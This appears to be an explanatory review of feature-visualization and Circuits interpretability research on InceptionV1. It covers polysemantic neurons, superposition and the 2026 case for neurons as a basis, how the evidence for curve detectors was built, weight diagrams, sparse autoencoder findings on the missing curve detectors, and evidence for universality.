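C = − Σₐ Σ_b≠ₐ [vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b)] / [‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖]

where a and b run over the images. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists are proportional.

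For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and four positions. In image A, the first neuron has an activation of 1 at all four positions and the second at only one. The Gram matrix, written as a list, is (4, 1, 1, 1). In image B the neurons swap roles, which gives (1, 1, 1, 4). The dot product is 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, and each list has a norm of √19, so the cosine is 10/19. The sum counts the pair twice, once in each order, so C is −20/19, or about −1.05. Two identical images would give −2. The program maximizes C together with the activations, so making the images differ raises the total.

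The Gram matrix sums over all positions, so moving the same eye to another corner barely changes it. The images therefore have to differ in which neurons are active together, which means differing in something like texture or style.

The diversity term changed the developers' reading of neuron 4a:143. The ordinary visualization showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward. The developers concluded that the neuron responds mainly to fur texture, and found this broadly correct when they checked it against dataset examples. Those examples included a photograph of a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur.

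This is a good example of how the method should work, because the pictures led to a prediction that photographs could have contradicted. It also suggests that the simple visualization was misleading in the way photographs are said to be, since it showed eyes that the neuron does not need.

Feature Visualization warns that the pressure for images to differ can make unrelated things appear, such as eyes, or separate facets unnaturally. The images for 5a:9, a neuron that responds to balls, showed several types but did not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. For 4a:143, an image without eyes that strongly activates the neuron shows that eyes are unnecessary, even if the image contains artifacts. But an extra eye in one of the images may be there only because it made that image different from the others.

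### Cats, foxes and cars

Optimizing images for neuron 4e:55 with a diversity term produced cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* describes the neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and calls such neurons polysemantic. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that it responds to a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the visualizations showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. By contrast, some neurons respond to several facets of one concept, such as dog heads facing left and right, or fur on a dog and fur-like texture on a spoon.

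Polysemantic neurons make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations.

*Feature Visualization* had already conceded that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units". The alternative is a direction in a layer, which is a weighted sum of its neurons' activations, such as 0.6 times one plus 0.8 times another. A program can maximize that sum as easily as a single activation. Maximizing the sum of a neuron for black-and-white images and one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic.

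There are infinitely many directions, and a clear picture does not identify the ones that matter. According to *Feature Visualization*, Szegedy and colleagues found random directions about as meaningful as single neurons, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues found single neurons interpretable more often. Olah and colleagues, who wrote the paper, had an experience in between, where random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than neurons. They hand-picked the directions they displayed, and they admitted they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions or whether any existed.

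These findings weaken an inference made throughout feature visualization, that a readable picture of a neuron shows the network uses that neuron as a unit. If random mixtures of neurons also often yield readable pictures, then such a picture is only modest evidence. It counts as evidence only because single neurons yield readable pictures more often than random mixtures do.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed an explanation for polysemantic neurons. They found a neuron in mixed4c that detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network seemed to spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. A layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially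 with n.

Suppose a car raises three dog neurons by 1 each, while any one dog raises only one of them by 1. A later neuron that computes max(0, a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 2) outputs 1 for the car and 0 for the dog. This causes few errors as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

The idea had a large influence. Anthropic (2023) cited the cat-and-car neuron in arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the early layers of InceptionV1 and called polysemantic neurons a roadblock for the original Circuits project.

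### The 2026 case for neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the discoverers of the car circuit, withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay argued that no later neuron takes the combination of dog neurons as input. In the example above, no neuron would add up a₁, a₂ and a₃, and without that neuron there is no reason to think that the network stored a car there. Cammarata also knew of no other published circuit of this kind.

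Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with improvements that help deep layers learn, while keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original network. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly legible. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict more neurons that mix unrelated things.

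The experiments are strong evidence that image classifiers do not need polysemantic neurons, but weaker evidence about the network studied in the Circuits thread, because the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it. Cammarata followed some of its least legible neurons through training and saw them expand into related inputs, but whether two inputs are related is partly a matter of judgment. The essay calls itself a working hypothesis, but it removes most of the support that the car circuit gave to superposition in InceptionV1, since that circuit was the only one shown in the Circuits thread.

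The rest of the recent evidence concerns language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main role. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single or dominant role, though some are "genuinely polysemantic". The study also used a form of activation maximization, in which a program worked from written descriptions of the neurons to compose texts that activated them more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

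Other results concern how many neurons a model uses at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, measured 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. A neuron with one clear job may therefore still be a small part of a computation that is hard to follow.

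Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic also studied language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, but looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a prompt about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist.

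Shone and Dunlap did not test image classifiers, so their result does not show that 4e:55 has a single hidden purpose. But the John neuron reveals a weakness in how researchers classified 4e:55. Optimized images and dataset examples show what activates a neuron, but researchers need the weights to learn what later layers do with the activation.

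## How the Circuits thread used images, examples and weights

The Circuits researchers planned to go through the roughly 10,000 neurons of InceptionV1, work out what each one responds to, and then read the weights between them. Olah and colleagues opened the thread with three claims:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks. A feature corresponds to a direction in a layer, often a single neuron, and people can understand it.
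- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can understand too.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. They called this universality.

"Zoom In" called its three claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. It suggested that the project could survive the failure of the universality claim, but not the failure of the other two.

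The researchers used optimized images to find something that makes each neuron respond, and dataset examples to look for other causes. They used the weights to learn how the network produces the response and how later neurons use it.

### A neuron for dog heads

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) used neuron 4b:409 to explain how to interpret an optimized image and photographs together. The photographs that activate the neuron suggest that it detects dog heads, but a neuron that detects snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads, could respond to the same photographs. The optimized image contains a snout, eyes and fur in a single arrangement, so Olah concluded that the neuron responds to something like a whole head.

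*Zoom In* makes the same kind of argument about a neuron that responds to dog heads in any pose. The neuron's optimized image has impossible geometry, but Olah and colleagues found it informative, and the photographs were consistent with it. They considered the image and photographs together "already quite a strong argument".

Comparing optimized images with dataset examples can catch serious errors. For example, it would expose the mismatch between donuts and feathers that Geirhos and colleagues built into a network. Smaller errors are harder to catch. The ordinary optimized image of the fur neuron 4a:143 has eyes that the neuron doesn't need, but photographs of dogs have eyes too, so comparing them with the image wouldn't reveal the error. The eyes in the image of 4b:409 therefore don't establish that this neuron needs them. Olah and colleagues suggested rendering dog heads from a 3D model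 to vary the angle. Rendering the same model without eyes would show whether 4b:409 needs them.

### Seven arguments for curve detectors

The most thorough case in the thread concerns a family of ten neurons in layer mixed3b. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves:

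1. Optimizing an image for any of them produces a curve. This remains true with a diversity term.
2. The photographs that activate them strongly contain curves in the expected orientation, and moderate activations come from less perfect curves.
3. They respond as expected to drawn curves, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.
4. When a researcher rotates a photograph that activates one of them, its response fades and the next neuron in the family takes over.
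5. Their incoming weights form a recognizable method for detecting curves.
6. Later neurons that use them respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. A network with hand-written weights, based on the same method, behaves much like the original.

Olah and colleagues concluded that any other stimulus for these neurons must be rare or activate them less. They also noted that none of the arguments is specific to curves, so researchers can use them to test other neurons.

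### One curve detector in detail

Cammarata and coworkers at OpenAI expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. Some experiments took a lot of manual work, so they concentrated on one neuron, 3b:379.

An optimized image is an extreme stimulus, and "Curve Detectors" acknowledged that a neuron could behave quite differently at ordinary activations. The paper therefore sampled ImageNet photographs from across the full activation range of one neuron, 3b:379, which fired in only 11% of cases. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the optimized image, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Straight lines mostly left the neuron near its firing threshold. Curves more than 45 degrees from its preferred orientation inhibited it most.

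Many of the top photographs showed clocks, so someone who saw only those might take 3b:379 for a clock detector. To find out what in a photograph the neuron responded to, the researchers multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to 3b:379. Before the cutoff at zero, 3b:379's activation is the sum of these products and a constant, so each product is exactly what one earlier neuron contributed. The researchers then used feature visualization to turn the contributions into a picture, which showed curves.

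Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve". These labels matched different levels of activation well. But strong activations are so rare that most images with curves seemed to activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labeling errors and the rarity of clear curves.

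They thought it more useful to measure each kind of image's contribution to the neuron's expected activation, calculated by multiplying activation by frequency. For example, an activation of 500 in one case out of 1,000 contributes as much as an activation of 5 in 100 cases out of 1,000. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves contributed 55% of the total.

The other 45% is the weakest point in the case. The researchers attributed it to labeling errors and noise, citing pictures of the contributions that revealed subtle curves in many images Cammarata had not labeled as curves. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata was seeing afterimages and could no longer judge the faint ones. However, the pictures came from feature visualization of earlier neurons, and the ones that matter most to 3b:379 detect lines and small curves, so the pictures would probably look somewhat curved whatever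 the photograph contained. A second person's labels would have been better evidence.

Drawings give clearer evidence because the researcher controls what is in them. Simple drawn curves raised 3b:379's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its dataset average, while color and brightness made little difference. An angle made of two straight lines activated the neuron when one line ran along the preferred curve, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner. These results also answer the worry that only an optimizer's strange images can activate a neuron so strongly.

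In the drawings, barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations, and the researchers expected to find worse cases among all possible images. "Curve detector" is therefore a good description of what 3b:379 usually does, but it doesn't let anyone predict the neuron's response to a particular curve with much precision.

### Images as names in a weight diagram

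Beyond the first layer, a weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons it connects detect. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) compares the problem to reverse engineering a compiled program, where an engineer has to name the stored values before the instructions make sense. The paper uses feature visualizations as automatic variable names. In its diagrams, an optimized image stands for each neuron, and a small grid shows the weights between two neurons.

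Each curve detector in mixed3b takes input from a 5-by-5 area, so 25 weights connect it to each neuron in mixed3a. Some of those mixed3a neurons are simpler, early curve detectors. The positive weights from an early detector to a full one with the same orientation form a curve, with zero or slightly negative weights around it. The full detector multiplies the early detector's activation at each position by the weight there and adds up the results. Suppose five positions along the curve have a weight of 2. If the early detector has an activation of 1 at all five, it contributes 10, but if it has that activation at only one, it contributes 2. The full detector therefore responds most when short pieces of curve lie all along a longer one.

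If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. This may explain why some curve detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while those in mixed3b do not. The pattern of weights rotates with the detector's orientation, so a researcher who understands one member of the family understands most of the others.

The 5-by-5 grid in the diagram is a simplification. InceptionV1 first compresses the previous layer into fewer channels and then applies the 5-by-5 filter. The researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the cutoff at zero between them. This often makes the structure easier to see, but it can hide a connection. Voss and colleagues showed this with 3b:345, a neuron that detects boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, whichever side the fine pattern is on.

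As a simplified example, suppose a fine pattern on the left excites detector P with a weight of 1 and inhibits detector Q with a weight of −1, and 3b:345 adds up P and Q. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results gives 1 − 1 = 0, which suggests that the fine pattern has no effect. But in the network, Q's activation cannot go below zero, so P contributes 1, Q contributes nothing, and 3b:345 responds.

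Diagrams usually include only the largest weights because there are too many small ones to examine. Voss and colleagues said they did not know how much the small weights matter.

### Writing and editing circuits

To test their reading of the weights, the researchers built a curve-detecting network themselves. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons in five layers. The network has about 50,000 parameters. Its first filters detect edges, later neurons combine these into lines and early curves, and the last layer combines those into full curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the network with InceptionV1 on drawn curves and found that its neurons approximated InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations.

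This is strong evidence that the researchers had found a method that works, because a vague or mistaken account would be unlikely to produce working curve detectors. It is weaker evidence that they had found everything the original neurons do. Drawings of curves cannot show whether a neuron also responds to something else, and the hand-written network handles colors and textures less well than InceptionV1. Some of the small weights that nobody understood may help with those.

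Editing a trained network tests a circuit more directly, since someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of a change. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. The two pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Olah reported that when the researchers removed a detector for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right. The experiment supports both the neuron's name and the account of its role, without relying on anyone's reading of an optimized image.

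### What depends on the optimized images

Most of the evidence for curve detectors does not depend on optimized images. The researchers needed no optimizer to collect photographs, rotate them or draw curves, and they tested the hand-written network on drawings. The arguments from weights require names for the neighboring neurons, and those names usually came from optimized images. But mixed3b is only a few layers from the pixels, so the researchers could trace its inputs back to first-layer filters they could view directly. For curve detectors, the optimized images mainly suggested the hypothesis and made the diagrams readable.

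The case for 4b:409 depends on them much more, because the neuron is several layers deeper and a convincing set of artificial dog heads takes far more work to make than a set of curves. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. The team used a range of techniques, but it cannot have spent months on each of these neurons. Cammarata and coworkers thought that an optimized image and dataset examples usually reveal a neuron family's main function at a glance. That may well be true, but the evidence for a typical one of the 3,000 is much thinner than the evidence for 3b:379.

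A wrong name can also lead to other errors. If 4b:409 were a snout detector, every diagram that included it would be misleading, and the names of later neurons that researchers interpreted with its help might be too. If each name independently had a 90% chance of being right, all the names in a five-neuron circuit would be right only 59% of the time. Checking the weights offers some protection, because a wrong name can make a connection look odd. But researchers who look at a few large weights and expect them to make sense can probably think of a plausible explanation for many of them.

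Olah and colleagues may have misread the optimized images of the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55. They relied on these images when they ruled out a property common to cats and cars. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that the neuron responds to a V shape found in both. If this is right, the images were accurate, but the researchers counted two meanings where the neuron had one. Drawings of V shapes could test the new reading, as drawings of curves tested 3b:379. Chris Potts of Stanford University, quoted in the same report, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

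An account of a circuit can also be wrong when its neurons are named correctly. Cammarata withdrew the superposition account of the car circuit because of how later neurons used the dog neurons, not because they were misnamed.

### Gaps in the curve family

Olah and colleagues wrote that the curve detectors together cover every orientation. Cammarata and coworkers plotted the responses in mixed3b and found two large gaps and some smaller ones. They thought "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves in two orientations, helped fill the gaps.

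In 2024 Liv Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* returned to the gaps in the orientations covered by the known curve detectors. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers that the thread had studied. For mixed3b, Gorton used only the branch with 5-by-5 filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated. When tested on drawn curves, some of the learned directions closely matched known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations in several of the gaps.

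Gorton also analyzed one double curve detector, 3b:359. The autoencoder represented it mainly with two single-curve directions and one double-curve direction. Gorton suspected that the double-curve direction was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty on using many directions at once. In these, the double-curve direction was weaker and the single-curve directions were stronger, which is consistent with that suspicion.

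Gorton calls the paper a very early report, and it offers examples rather than a systematic survey. In a later experiment on all branches of mixed3b, Gorton found that even the most concentrated directions had only about 80% of their positive weight in the 5-by-5 branch. An autoencoder trained on that branch alone will therefore miss some features. Still, the paper's results show that studying the layer neuron by neuron had missed part of the family that researchers knew best, and that the thread's tests work on directions as well as neurons.

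It is less clear how many curve detectors the layer has. Orientation varies continuously around a circle, and Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* argues that no single autoencoder feature can capture a whole curved structure, though its example used synthetic data. If the same holds in mixed3b, Gorton's new detectors may be segments of a continuous range, and an autoencoder with other settings might divide that range differently. Gorton's evidence is about what activates the new directions. Testing whether InceptionV1 uses them as separate features would require tracing which later neurons respond to each one.

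Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the work to layers mixed4a through mixed4e. The optimized images there were often too abstract to interpret alone, so Bozoukov also used dataset examples, which agreed with the images more often than not. In one circuit, features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c. This resembles the dog-head circuit from 2020, though Bozoukov gives only a few such examples.

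### Evidence from other networks

Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the thread's evidence for universality was anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and some of the same low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places. They warned that different features can look alike, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector would respond to many of the same photographs. A proper test would follow a feature through several layers of several networks and check whether similar weights build it each time.

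*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes similar circuits in three vision transformers, including DINOv2 and the image side of CLIP. These circuits combine lines at different angles into curve detectors. The examples are selected, but the resemblance is more impressive because transformers process images quite differently from InceptionV1. Curves may be an unusually favorable case, though. Olah noted in 2020 that some networks, such as those trained to play Atari games, seemed to mostly lack features that people could interpret.
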